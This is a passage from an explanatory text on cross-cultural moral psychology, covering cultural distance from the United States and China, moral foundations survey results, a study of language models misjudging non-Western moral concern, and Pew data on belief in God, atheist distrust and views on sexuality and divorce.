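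Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged such distances over a wide range of questions from two waves of the World Values Survey, with 170,247 respondents in 80 countries. They first merged graded answers, so that "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as the same. This keeps a national habit of choosing extreme answers from looking like a difference in belief, but it also hides differences in how strongly people hold a view. Mohammad Atari and co-authors later compared these distances with a language model's answers in *Which Humans?*.

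| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Brazil | 0.072 | 0.159 |
| South Korea | 0.092 | 0.073 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | 0.222 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Qatar | 0.176 | 0.262 |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
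| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Vietnam and Qatar are almost equally far from the United States, but Vietnam is the closest country to China in the dataset and Qatar is the farthest. Calling both non-WEIRD therefore gives almost no information about either. Western countries aren't all culturally close to each other either, since Sweden is farther from the United States than Brazil, South Korea or India is. Two countries at similar distances from both the United States and China can still be far from each other, as Sweden and Colombia are, at a distance of 0.261.

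An overall distance can mislead anyone interested in one moral question, because it averages over many subjects, from family to churchgoing. On divorce alone, the United States is closer to Sweden (0.08) than to India (0.18) in Pew's figures, whereas India is closer in the table. The overall figure is more useful to a developer choosing a varied set of countries for testing a model.

Some evidence supports the claim that Americans are unusual. Distance from the United States correlates with many psychological measures, including an index of individualism, with which its correlation is −0.51. Distance from China has a correlation close to zero with the same index. Muthukrishna and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Americans may really be outliers, or Western psychologists may have chosen to measure traits on which other people seemed different from them. If Chinese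 psychologists had chosen the traits, China might have looked like the outlier. China already does on long-term orientation, a measure of how much a society plans for the future.

The distances are fairly stable. Dropping half the questions at random changes the distances from the United States by only about 0.013, though that is enough to reorder countries with similar distances, such as South Korea and India. Africa and the Middle East have the thinnest coverage, so the full range of distances may be wider than the published range.

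The same formula works for regions within a country. The average distance between regions is 0.01 in the United States, 0.05 in China, 0.09 in the European Union and 0.11 in India. On average, two regions of India are farther apart than India as a whole is from the United States.

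## Moral concerns beyond harm and fairness

Cultural distance measures how much two populations' answers differ, but it doesn't explain why one condemns an act that the other tolerates. Both may believe that only harm and unfairness make an act wrong, but disagree about who gets hurt. Or one may condemn some acts that hurt nobody.

The American anthropologist Richard Shweder defended the second explanation. He distinguished three codes of ethics, which societies use to different degrees. In the ethics of autonomy, people are individuals with preferences and rights, and it is wrong to harm them, treat them unjustly or interfere with their free choice. In the ethics of community, people hold roles, such as daughter or soldier, and owe others duty, respect and obedience. In the ethics of divinity, people are spiritual beings who must avoid pollution, so a degrading act can be wrong even if nobody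 suffers. A woman who wants to leave an unhappy marriage might hear from a friend that she has a right to be happy, from an uncle that a wife has duties to two families, and from a priest that marriage is sacred.

In 1987 Shweder and two colleagues reported that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar treated rules about food, clothing and sex roles as moral obligations that hold everywhere, while Americans regarded some of the same matters as custom. One rule forbade widows to eat fish. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues objected that people in the town believed fish arouses sexual appetite, which would lead a widow who ate it to offend her dead husband's spirit. According to that belief, eating fish wrongs the husband, and an American who shared the belief might condemn it too.

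### Harmless acts that offend

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) tried to meet this objection in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* with stories about acts that offend people but harm no one. In one story, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car kills it. In others, a woman cuts up an old national flag to clean her bathroom, a son breaks a promise to visit his dead mother's grave, and a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

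The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, poor Recife in the northeast and richer Porto Alegre in the far south. In each city, they interviewed 30 upper-class adults, 30 lower-class adults, 30 upper-class children and 30 lower-class children. The upper-class adults were university students. The lower-class adults included maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre, night-school pupils in Recife and passersby outside a McDonald's in Philadelphia.

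After each story, interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether the act would bother the listener, and whether someone should stop or punish the person who did it. They also asked whether it would be all right for the act to be common in one country and unknown in another. People who see a rule as only a custom usually accept that other countries don't follow it, so the researchers took "no" as a sign of a moral judgment. The table gives the adults' answers in percent, averaged over the five stories.

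| Adults | Someone is hurt | Would be bothered | Stop or punish | Wrong in any country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower class | 40 | 61 | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, students | 41 | 50 | 35 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 51 | 63 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 35 | 44 | 34 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 34 | 73 | 63 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, students | 28 | 65 | 19 | 14 |

Among adults, class mattered far more than country. The two Philadelphia groups came from the same part of the city but are 49 points apart in the last column, while the lower-class adults of Philadelphia and Recife are only 7 points apart. Psychologists who had tested only students would have concluded that Americans rarely treat harmless acts as moral issues. Among children, the city mattered too. Poorer children in Recife said most often that an act would be wrong in any country, in 93 percent of their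 answers, and richer children in Philadelphia said so least often, in 25 percent.

The adult groups did not differ significantly in how much harm they saw, though children in Recife saw more than children in Philadelphia. When Haidt and his co-authors kept only the cases in which a listener called the act harmless but bothersome, the class gap remained in all three cities. The Philadelphia students were bothered about as often as the poorer adults in Recife, but they seldom concluded that the act was wrong everywhere.

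Class differences in the study overlapped with differences in schooling, religion and, in two of the cities, race. In Philadelphia, all the richer participants were white and all the poorer ones were Black. Race can't be the whole explanation, because everyone interviewed in Porto Alegre was white and the gap there was still 35 points. The study also gives only modest support to Shweder's third code, since adults appealed to purity, sin or human dignity in 12 percent of their explanations, mostly in response to the chicken story.

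Some psychologists still hold that nearly all moral judgment is based on harm. An article in The Psychologist argues that people see immorality and harm in the same acts, and that this is no coincidence. However, in the groups that mostly condemned the acts, listeners' verdicts on whether an act was "wrong in any country" matched whether they saw a victim in only 56 percent of cases, and matched whether the act bothered them in 70 percent. This result is compatible with a more cautious version of the harm theory, in which people may condemn an act because it could easily have hurt someone. For instance, dog meat might carry disease, even if this family stayed healthy.

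### Why fairness became two foundations

In 2004 Haidt and Craig Joseph turned ideas like Shweder's into moral foundations theory. They proposed that people everywhere are prepared to respond to a few kinds of moral concern, and that each culture builds its own morality on them. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The ethics of autonomy corresponds roughly to care and fairness, the ethics of community to loyalty and authority, and the ethics of divinity to purity.

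The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire had 30 questions and worked tolerably in the United States, where liberals score slightly higher on care and fairness and conservatives score higher on the other three foundations. It worked much less well elsewhere. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reviews the problems before presenting a replacement. Much of the early data came from visitors to an English-language academic website. A shorter version, tested in 27 countries, lacked the measurement invariance needed to compare national averages. Another team found the five foundations stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD samples, but it had sorted all countries into just those two groups. Even the division of the questions into five foundations did not hold between Iran and the United States.

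Another problem with fairness was that it mixed two principles, equality and proportionality. Suppose two people pick apples together and one picks twice as many as the other. Under equality, each gets half. Under proportionality, the faster picker gets two thirds. A person can still care about both principles, for example by favoring merit pay and a smaller gap between rich and poor. With a single fairness score, a country where people want equal incomes could look the same as one where people want hard work rewarded.

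Atari and his co-authors wrote 116 statements and cut them to 36, six for each of six moral foundations, after trials in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. The main cross-cultural study covered 3,902 people in 19 other countries. Their equality and proportionality scores had an average correlation of only 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates, which supports treating the two as separate foundations.

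All six equality statements concern money, resources or the division of rewards. A high score means that people want similar incomes, but it does not measure views on equal rights for women and men. Egypt has the highest equality score of the 19 countries.

### How the six concerns vary

| Country | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Mean of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
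| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 | 4.18 |
| Nigeria | 4.32 | 2.90 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 | 3.91 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 3.24 | 4.27 | 3.87 | 3.68 | 3.25 | 3.71 |
| France | 4.08 | 3.23 | 4.12 | 3.86 | 3.88 | 3.09 | 3.71 |
| Colombia | 3.83 | 2.91 | 3.69 | 3.67 | 3.84 | 2.98 | 3.49 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 | 3.33 |
| New Zealand | 3.84 | 2.61 | 3.61 | 3.22 | 3.48 | 2.58 | 3.22 |
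| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 2.73 |

In all 19 countries, people scored higher on average on proportionality than on equality, and higher on care than on purity. About 205 people answered in each country, so chance alone can shift a national mean by about 0.1 either way.

Japan has the lowest score on every foundation except purity. Without Japan, the gap between the highest and lowest country is 1.68 points for purity and 1.20 for loyalty, but only 0.73 for authority, slightly less than for care. Distance from the United States also correlates more strongly with purity (0.43) and loyalty (0.25) than with authority (0.15) or care (0.16). These results give little support to the common idea that Westerners care about harm while everyone else cares about authority. The authority statements cover parents, elders and traditions as well as leaders, so they measure something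 broader than the single question on respect for authority used in the cultural map.

Some of the differences may come from how people use the scale. All 36 statements express a moral concern, so someone who tends to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes will score high on all six foundations. Subtracting each country's own mean is a rough correction. Raw purity scores would group Japan with Ireland, but after the correction Japan is close to Nigeria. Purity is 0.10 below the country's mean in Japan, 0.11 below in Nigeria and 0.82 below in Ireland.

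Purity varies the most between countries and is also the hardest to compare. Atari and colleagues accepted a foundation as comparable if no more than 25 percent of the item parameters differed between countries. For purity, 39.5 percent of the intercepts differed. Loyalty barely passed, at 24.6 percent. The two statements that correlate most closely with the purity score praise chastity and virginity before marriage, while the one about treating the body as a temple correlates more with authority than with purity. A high national purity score is therefore mainly evidence about attitudes to sexual restraint.

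These results cannot yet be turned into a world average. The 19 countries do not include China, India or Indonesia, which together have nearly two fifths of the world's people. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures*, the researchers acknowledge that their respondents had enough education to complete the survey online. If schooling makes people less likely to see harmless acts as morally wrong, as the interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia suggest, the scores for purity may be too low, especially in countries where few people have much schooling.

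### Religion and politics

Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45. The order was the same for the other five foundations, including care. But religion and country are hard to separate in these figures because most of the Muslims lived in four Arab countries.

A second analysis used all six scores at once to predict how religious people said they were. Purity was by far the strongest predictor. Christians and Muslims both scored higher on care than the nonreligious did, but among people with the same scores on the other foundations, those who scored higher on care tended to be slightly less religious.

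Of the moral foundations, equality and authority had the largest weights in predicting political position. Each extra point on equality went with a position 0.57 points further left on a ten-point left-right scale, and each extra point on authority went with a position 0.55 points further right. This calculation gives each country its own baseline but assumes that each foundation's link to politics is equally strong in every country.

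There is some reason to doubt that assumption, because the foundations cluster differently from country to country. In the United States, Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality form one cluster and the other four foundations form another. In Peru, equality clusters with purity instead, and in the other 16 countries all six foundations form a single cluster. So in most of these countries, people who stress loyalty and authority tend to stress care too. Giving a model the values of American conservatives would be a poor way to make it resemble Nigerians, who score high on both authority and care.

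### Cooperation and civility

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry rejects the list of moral foundations. In his theory of morality as cooperation, moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of living together. He derives seven goods from these problems, and purity isn't one of them. The seven are helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting what others already possess.

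In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for judgments about these seven kinds of behavior. They found 962, and all but one were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a show of dominance. This is strong evidence that people nearly everywhere value cooperation, but much weaker evidence that morality consists of nothing else, because the researchers looked only for the kinds of behavior their theory names. The man with the chicken is an awkward case for Curry, because most poorer adults in all three cities condemned him even though he didn't clearly fail to cooperate with anyone.

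In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Emma Buchtel and colleagues compared the behaviors that Chinese and Western respondents call immoral. Westerners tied "immoral" closely to serious harm, whereas Chinese respondents were more likely to use its usual translation, *bu daode*, for uncivilized conduct, such as spitting in the street. A Chinese speaker who doesn't call a murder *bu daode* may find the word too mild. Survey questions about what is "immoral" can therefore measure vocabulary as well as values. The justifiability items avoid this word, but "justifiable" needs translating too.

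### What language models expect of other nations

A developer without survey data for a country might ask a language model what its people value. Aliah Zewail and three co-authors tested how well this works in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). They asked models to predict how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the new questionnaire, rather than asking for the models' own values.

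Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the researchers repeated each question ten times, which makes 17,280 answers for 36 statements and 48 countries. They collected six times that many, 103,680, from several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They compared the predictions with the answers of 90,802 people, weighted by age and sex, and ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google.

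The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Canada and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. Their total error was largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers calculated the total error for each country by squaring the error on each foundation, adding the squares and taking the square root. For example, a model that was 0.6 too low on purity, 0.3 too low on equality and right on everything else would have a total error of 0.67.

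The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and put the questions to the models in the same languages. The models again underestimated non-Western concern, so asking in English was not the main cause. The pattern also appeared in data from 63 countries based on Curry's theory. Mohammad Atari, who worked on both the questionnaire and this study, suspects that the underestimation comes from the training text and the later adjustments that make a model acceptable as a chatbot, but the study does not separate their effects.

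The survey was online, so respondents were probably better educated than their compatriots. If education lowers purity scores, the models' predictions for purity were even further from the national averages than the study shows. By contrast, a tendency to agree with survey statements could exaggerate the difference in overall concern. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make smaller errors. According to UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail concludes that social scientists should not replace human participants with such models. A developer who wants an AI to follow Moroccan opinion has the same reason to survey Moroccans instead of relying on a model's predictions.

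### A promise to a dying mother

The son in the 1993 story promised his dying mother that he would visit her grave every week, but then became too busy. Of the poorer adults in Recife, 87 percent said that breaking such a promise is wrong in any country, compared with 20 percent of the Philadelphia students.

Suppose he asks an assistant whether he may stop going. An assistant that considered only care and fairness would give the promise some weight, because people rely on promises, but his mother can no longer be disappointed. It would ask whether his absence would hurt a living relative. If not, it would tell him he can stop without guilt and go when he misses her. An assistant that considered all six foundations would also count his loyalty to his family, the respect a son owes a parent and the sanctity of the grave. It would probably tell him to keep his word and ask a brother or sister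 to go in his place in weeks when he can't.

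## The belief that morality requires God

Since 2002, Pew Research Center has asked people directly whether morality depends on belief in God. The purity scores in the questionnaire studies, which were higher among religious people, do not measure this. In Pew's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026), respondents chose the statement closer to their own view, "even if neither is exactly right". The options were that belief in God is necessary for being moral and having good values, or that it is not necessary, with no middle option.

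The latest answers come from the 25-country survey that also asked about divorce. It included 28,333 adults outside the United States. *In the U.S. and other countries, fewer people now say it's necessary* (Evans, 2026) compares the answers with the share of people in each country who believe in God, which Pew measured in 2023 or 2024. The table shows both percentages for 15 of the 25 countries, along with the 2019 answers.

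| Country | Necessary, 2025 | Necessary, 2019 | Believe in God |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| Kenya | 94 | 95 | 100 |
| India | 85 | 79 | 97 |
| South Africa | 80 | 84 | 95 |
| Nigeria | 77 | 93 | 100 |
| Turkey | 76 | 75 | 96 |
| Brazil | 74 | 84 | 98 |
| Mexico | 53 | 55 | 94 |
| South Korea | 47 | 45 | 47 |
| Argentina | 44 | 55 | 90 |
| Japan | 34 | 39 | 46 |
| United States | 31 | 36 | 78 |
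| Germany | 21 | 37 | 56 |
| Poland | 16 | 36 | 83 |
| Sweden | 10 | 9 | 33 |

Pew interviewed people face to face in ten countries, by phone in 13, and mainly online in the United States and Australia. All eight countries where a majority said "necessary" are among the ten with face-to-face interviews. These shares may be too high, because people tend to give a visitor the acceptable answer. Pew found no major difference between phone and online answers in the United States in 2014, but that test did not include home visits. In Greece, the share who said "necessary" fell from 53 percent in 2019, when Pew interviewed in person, to 40 percent in 2022, when it interviewed by phone. Even if the change of method caused the whole drop, subtracting 13 points from the share in each of the eight countries would remove the majority only in Mexico.

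### Belief in God without the link to morality

Countries where more people believe in God also tend to have more people who say that morality requires this belief, with a correlation of 0.82 across the 25 countries. The link also holds within countries. In Hungary, two thirds of those who call religion very important to them say that morality requires belief in God, compared with 19 percent of everyone else.

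Poland is the clearest exception. There, 83 percent believe in God and 80 percent say it is not necessary to do so to be moral, so at least 63 percent hold both views. The figure is approximate because the two surveys were a year apart and used different methods. By the same arithmetic, at least 46 percent of Americans believe in God and think people can be moral without that belief. In most of the advanced economies Pew surveyed in 2022, at least half of those who belonged to a religion said that morality does not require belief in God, according to Sight Magazine.

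Catholic teaching may partly explain Poland's result, because the Church holds that people can know basic moral rules by reason, without faith. But Brazil and Mexico also have long Catholic traditions, and majorities in both say belief in God is necessary to be moral. Wealth and schooling probably matter too. Pew Research Center's *Worldwide, Many See Belief in God as Essential to Morality* (2014), a survey of 39 countries, found that people in poorer countries were more likely to say belief is necessary. So were Americans without a college degree (59 percent, against 37 percent of graduates). The United States was the main exception among rich countries, with 53 percent saying in 2011 that belief is necessary. Its share is now close to Greece's.

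### Trends since 2002

Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who say belief in God is necessary for morality fell in 11 countries. The largest drop was in Germany, from 37 to 21 percent. Poland's share fell from 29 to 16 percent, but Pew switched from home visits to phone calls there, which may account for some of the change. Outside Europe, the shares in Nigeria, Brazil and Argentina have each fallen by at least 10 points since 2019.

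In India, by contrast, the share rose from 70 percent in the winter of 2013–14 to 79 percent in 2019 and 85 percent in 2025. Evans also counts Indonesia as rising, but its share was already 98 percent in 2007.

Some of these changes may be noise. Kenya's share fell from 92 percent in 2011 to 79 percent in 2013, then rose to 95 percent in 2019, which is hard to explain by real changes in belief. Two phone surveys in the United States in 2002 gave 47 and 58 percent. India's rise is more credible because it appears in two successive intervals.

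Opinion on this question can change even where nearly everyone believes in God, as it did in Nigeria and India. Loss of faith can hardly explain the 16-point fall in Nigeria's share. More Nigerians seem to have decided that people who don't believe in God can be good, or to have understood the question differently.

### The missing figure for China

China was not among the 25 countries. According to Pew Research Center's *Measuring Religion in China* (2023), the Chinese authorities do not let foreign organizations conduct surveys there. Pew had previously published two results for China, using data it bought from a Chinese company. The share answering "necessary" was 17 percent in the first, listed in *Pew Global Attitudes Survey* (Khan, 2007), and 14 percent in the second, from 2014. Pew withdrew both in May 2014 because of a mistranslation.

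ChinaFile's *Chinese Atheists?* had pointed out the problem. The Chinese version translated God as *shangdi*, a word that once meant a supreme deity but that people in China today associate almost entirely with Protestant Christianity. Pew at first defended the translation. The article contrasts Pew's result with a study of 3,196 Chinese by Yao Xinzhong and Paul Badham, in which 77 percent believed in moral causality, the idea that wrongdoing brings retribution. Someone with that belief could still have rejected the statement about *shangdi*.

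There is therefore no valid Chinese figure in Pew's series for any year. The closest substitute is an international poll, reported in the World Economic Forum's *Losing their religion?* (2017), that asked about belief in God rather than whether morality requires it. In that poll, 16 percent of Chinese said they believed in God. The word "God" may cause the same trouble there, so the result may not show that few Chinese people think morality requires such belief. The lack of a Chinese figure matters for any population-weighted figure, since China has about a sixth of the world's people.

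The 2025 survey also left out Pakistan and Bangladesh, where 88 and 90 percent said in 2007 that belief in God is necessary for morality, according to Khan's list. In Egypt that year, Pew Research Center (2007) found that none of its 1,000 respondents disagreed with this view.

### Experiments on distrust of atheists

People who say that belief is necessary may simply expect atheists to behave worse. Asking them outright would have drawbacks, because some would hide a prejudice and others might not know they had one. Gervais, Xygalatas and colleagues (2017), in *Global evidence of extreme intuitive moral prejudice against atheists*, used an indirect test instead. They gave 3,256 people in 13 countries and territories a story about a man who tortures animals as a child and later murders and mutilates five homeless people. Participants then judged which was more probable:

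- The man is a teacher.
- The man is a teacher and does not believe in God.

For a randomly chosen half of the participants, the second option described a teacher who is a religious believer. Every teacher who doesn't believe in God is also a teacher, so the longer description can never be more probable than the shorter one. People still choose it when the added detail seems to fit the story, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. If more participants make this mistake when the detail is atheism than when it is religion, participants find the murderer more typical of atheists than of believers. The experiment can show this without asking anyone to compare the two groups openly.

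Overall, the estimated error rate was 58 percent with the atheist and 30 percent with the believer. The next table compares some of the results with Pew's for 2025, in percent.

| Country | Error, atheist teacher | Error, religious teacher | Belief necessary (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 77 | 34 | 85 |
| United Arab Emirates | 71 | 24 | – |
| China | 70 | 43 | – |
| United States | 64 | 26 | 31 |
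| Australia | 54 | 29 | 11 |
| Netherlands | 49 | 28 | 18 |
| United Kingdom | 48 | 30 | 22 |
| New Zealand | 43 | 31 | – |
| Finland | 29 | 27 | – |

Atheists showed the bias too. For people who rated their belief in God at 0 out of 100, the statistical model gave error rates of 52 and 28 percent. A separate analysis of only the 553 people with that rating gave a smaller gap, 61 against 50 percent. Finland was the only country with practically no difference between the two versions, and the evidence from New Zealand was weaker than elsewhere. The participants had an average age of 25, and 69 percent were female, so the numbers are not national averages.

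Some participants may have taken "a teacher" to mean a teacher who believes in God when the other option was an atheist. Choosing the atheist would then not be a logical error, but it would still show that they suspected atheists more than believers.

In further experiments about other wrongs, people also associated atheists more than believers with leaving a restaurant without paying, and they thought a priest who molested boys was more likely to be one who did not believe in God. An earlier study, Gervais's *Everything Is Permitted?* (2014), found that people considered the man who has sex with a dead chicken, from the harmless-offense stories, more typical of atheists than of any of five ethnic groups.

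A rival explanation is that atheism is unusual in many places and people associate unusual traits with unusual acts. Dayer, Aswamenakul and colleagues (2024), in *Intuitive moral bias favors the religiously faithful*, tested this with 744 Americans and 358 New Zealanders. They repeated the murder story and added one about a man who rescues stray animals and takes homeless families into his house. If this explanation were right, people should also have linked atheism with extraordinary kindness.

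They did the opposite. With the kind man, 4 percent of Americans chose the atheist teacher and 60 percent chose the religious one. In New Zealand, the figures were 5 and 49 percent. With the murderer, the American error rates were 64 percent for the atheist and 18 percent for the believer. In New Zealand they were 45 and 27 percent, a clearer difference than in the 2017 experiment. The gap was larger for the kind man than for the murderer in both countries, so part of what looks like distrust of atheists may be a good opinion of believers.

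The bias against atheists does not extend to every wrong. In *The Limits of Antiatheist Prejudice*, people attributed acts that harm animals to believers more often than to nonbelievers. They also chose a believer over an atheist for a job that involved harming animals, because they expected believers to place humans further above other species.

Secularization has not removed the preference for religious belief. Gervais, McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Belief in belief*, found that even atheists in eight comparatively secular countries intuitively favored it over atheism. The eight included Sweden, Japan and China (NOMIS Foundation, *Even atheists in secular countries show intuitive preferences for religious belief*, 2025). *Faithless Found* (2025) reports that Americans did not become less prejudiced against atheists after learning that atheists are more common than people think, although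 those who had more contact with atheists felt more warmly toward them.

### What people mean by "necessary"

Gervais and colleagues concluded that people around the world intuitively see religious belief as a necessary safeguard against grossly immoral conduct. This goes further than their results, because a participant can suspect that a serial killer is an atheist and still think that nearly all atheists are decent, just as someone can assume a killer is a man and still think that few men are killers.

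Distrust of atheists also follows a different pattern from the answers to Pew's question. Within countries, strong believers and nonbelievers showed the bias to about the same degree in the 2017 experiment, and Dayer and colleagues found only modest differences. But on Pew's question, religious and less religious Hungarians are nearly 50 points apart. In Australia, where 11 percent say morality requires belief, participants were almost twice as likely to make the error with the atheist. Many people apparently distrust atheists without thinking that morality requires belief, so distrust alone can't explain who chooses "necessary".

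Someone may also regard belief in God as a moral duty. If worship is a duty, an honest and generous atheist still fails in one part of morality, much as a generous man who neglects his parents does. In this sense of "moral", the statement is true almost by definition, and someone can accept it without expecting atheists to steal or kill.

Others may choose "necessary" to show loyalty to their religion. Pew's respondents had to pick one of two statements, even if both seemed wrong to them, and a devout person may not want to pick the one that makes God sound optional. This is especially plausible in Indonesia, where belief in one God is the first of the state's five founding principles. It may also have contributed to the rise in India, where belief in God was already nearly universal. But loyalty to a religion does not always lead to this answer, as Poland shows. Researchers could separate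 these motives by asking whether an atheist can be honest, whether God's commands make acts right, and whether everyone has a duty to worship.

### Divine command theory and secular ethics

Philosophers and theologians have mostly argued about whether moral truth depends on God, which is a different question from whether people must believe in him to be good. According to divine command theory, acts are right because God commands them and wrong because he forbids them. If so, an atheist who keeps her promises is doing what God commands without knowing it, and a supporter of the theory can tell Pew that belief is not necessary. An atheist can tell Pew that it is necessary because he thinks most people behave well only when they fear divine punishment. The ancient Chinese philosopher Mozi made a similar practical claim when he called belief in ghosts essential for moral restraint.

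The best-known objection to divine command theory comes from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. Applied to a single God, the question creates a dilemma. If God commands honesty because honesty is good, it was good before he commanded it. If it is good only because he commands it, cruelty would have been good had he commanded that.

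The American philosopher Robert Adams answered that only the commands of a loving God create obligations, and a loving God would not command cruelty. Critics ask what makes love good. Adams held that God's own nature is the standard of goodness, but critics ask whether that nature would then be good whatever it was like. Medieval Muslim theologians had a similar dispute. The Ashʿarites held that God's command makes an act good, while the Muʿtazilites held that reason can recognize good and evil independently.

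Secular theories base morality on something other than God. Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on well-being, and contractualists by rules that people could reasonably agree to. Religious critics ask why anyone should follow these theories when they could gain by doing wrong and escape punishment. Dostoevsky raised this worry in *The Brothers Karamazov*, where a character asks whether everything is permitted without God. Secular philosophers can reply that fear of divine punishment gives people a motive to obey but does not explain why cruelty is wrong.

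Surveys cannot settle this argument. Even if all the world's adults gave the same answer, they could be wrong about whether God's commands make acts right, and Socrates' dilemma would still need an answer. The claim that atheists behave worse can be tested, but only by observing how people behave. Gervais and colleagues point out that highly secular societies are among the most stable and cooperative in the world. That doesn't fit the idea that societies need widespread religious belief to hold together, though wealth and good government could explain these societies' stability and cooperation.

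Agreement among many people can be evidence when each has thought about the question independently, but most people learn what to think about God from their parents, schools and neighbors. Many of the 99 percent in Indonesia who said "necessary" would probably have chosen the other statement if they had grown up in Sweden, and vice versa.

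## Sexuality, marriage and the roles of women and men

A country's beliefs about God only partly predict its views on sex. Brazilians are more than twice as likely as Americans to say that morality requires belief in God, but fewer of them call homosexuality morally unacceptable (28 percent, compared with 39 percent of Americans).

These figures come from the same 2025 Pew Research Center survey as the divorce figures. It asked adults in 25 countries about nine behaviors: extramarital affairs, marijuana, gambling, pornography, abortion, homosexuality, alcohol, divorce and contraception. The table shows the percentage of adults in 11 of those countries who said a behavior is morally unacceptable.

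| Country | Homosexuality | Abortion | Divorce | Affairs | Contraceptives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5 | 5 | 4 | 77 | 1 |
| France | 12 | 11 | 6 | 53 | 2 |
| United States | 39 | 47 | 23 | 90 | 8 |
| Japan | 21 | 18 | 7 | 65 | 6 |
| South Korea | 56 | 42 | 12 | 83 | 10 |
| Brazil | 28 | 73 | 21 | 77 | 18 |
| Turkey | 80 | 51 | 17 | 92 | 18 |
| Kenya | 80 | 81 | 30 | 70 | 28 |
| India | 59 | 67 | 65 | 77 | 48 |
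| Indonesia | 93 | 93 | 45 | 92 | 28 |
| Nigeria | 96 | 86 | 55 | 83 | 47 |

Countries disagree more about homosexuality than about any of the other behaviors, with a gap of 91 percentage points between Sweden and Nigeria. Abortion comes close, with a gap of 88 points. Countries differ much less on affairs, which at least half the adults in each of the 25 countries condemn. Most people in most countries accept contraception, but nearly half of Indians and Nigerians object to it.

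A country that is strict about one of these issues may be permissive about another. Brazilians, Mexicans and Argentines object to abortion far more than to homosexuality. Turks object more to homosexuality than to abortion, and they are less likely than Americans to condemn divorce. Pew Research Center's *Morality Interactive Topline Results* (2014), which covers a 2013 survey that included more Muslim countries, shows an even sharper contrast. In Egypt and Jordan, 95 percent called homosexuality unacceptable, but only 7 percent of Egyptians and 6 percent of Jordanians said the same of divorce, compared with 22 percent of Americans. This may be partly because Islamic law permits divorce, although 73 percent of Pakistanis condemned it.

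### The third answer

Many respondents chose Pew's third answer, that a behavior is not a moral issue, and the majority view can depend on how an analyst counts them. On homosexuality, 39 percent of Americans chose "morally wrong" (Pew's wording in the United States), 37 percent said it is not a moral issue and 23 percent called it acceptable. Disapproval is the most common single answer, but 60 percent of Americans chose one of the two answers that express no objection.

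Pew did not ask people why they said that something is not a moral issue, and their reasons can differ. Someone who thinks people are born gay may find it as odd to call homosexuality acceptable as to call left-handedness acceptable. The 27 percent of French adults who say that an affair is not a moral issue may think that it concerns only the couple, or that it is unwise rather than wrong.

Instead of choosing one of the three answers, some respondents volunteered that it depends on the situation. Pew Research Center recorded this reply in every country surveyed except Australia and the United States. When asked about abortion, 20 percent of Poles and 26 percent of Israelis gave this reply. The 32 percent of Poles who call abortion unacceptable therefore do not include people who object only to some abortions.

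### Divisions within the West

Thirteen of the 25 countries are Western by this report's definition, and they often disagree with one another. Americans' views on abortion are closer to those of Turks than to those of the British, 20 percent of whom object to it. Disapproval of homosexuality is 34 percent in Hungary, 30 percent in Greece and 5 percent in Germany.

Americans are among the strictest people in the West on some moral issues but not on others. They are far more likely than the French or Germans to condemn affairs, but only 29 percent of them object to gambling, compared with 71 percent of Italians. Sweden is permissive about sex but strict about drugs, and 59 percent of Swedes call using marijuana unacceptable, compared with 23 percent of Americans and 19 percent of Canadians. A developer who asked for "Western values" on marijuana or gambling would have to specify which Western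 country they meant.

### Differences between men and women, age groups and religions

Women disapprove of pornography more than men do in nearly all the countries. The gap is 22 percentage points in both Spain and South Korea. Women also tend to be stricter about gambling, alcohol and marijuana. But men are usually more likely than women to call homosexuality unacceptable. In Greece, 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women do, and in the United Kingdom, 20 percent of men and 11 percent of women do.

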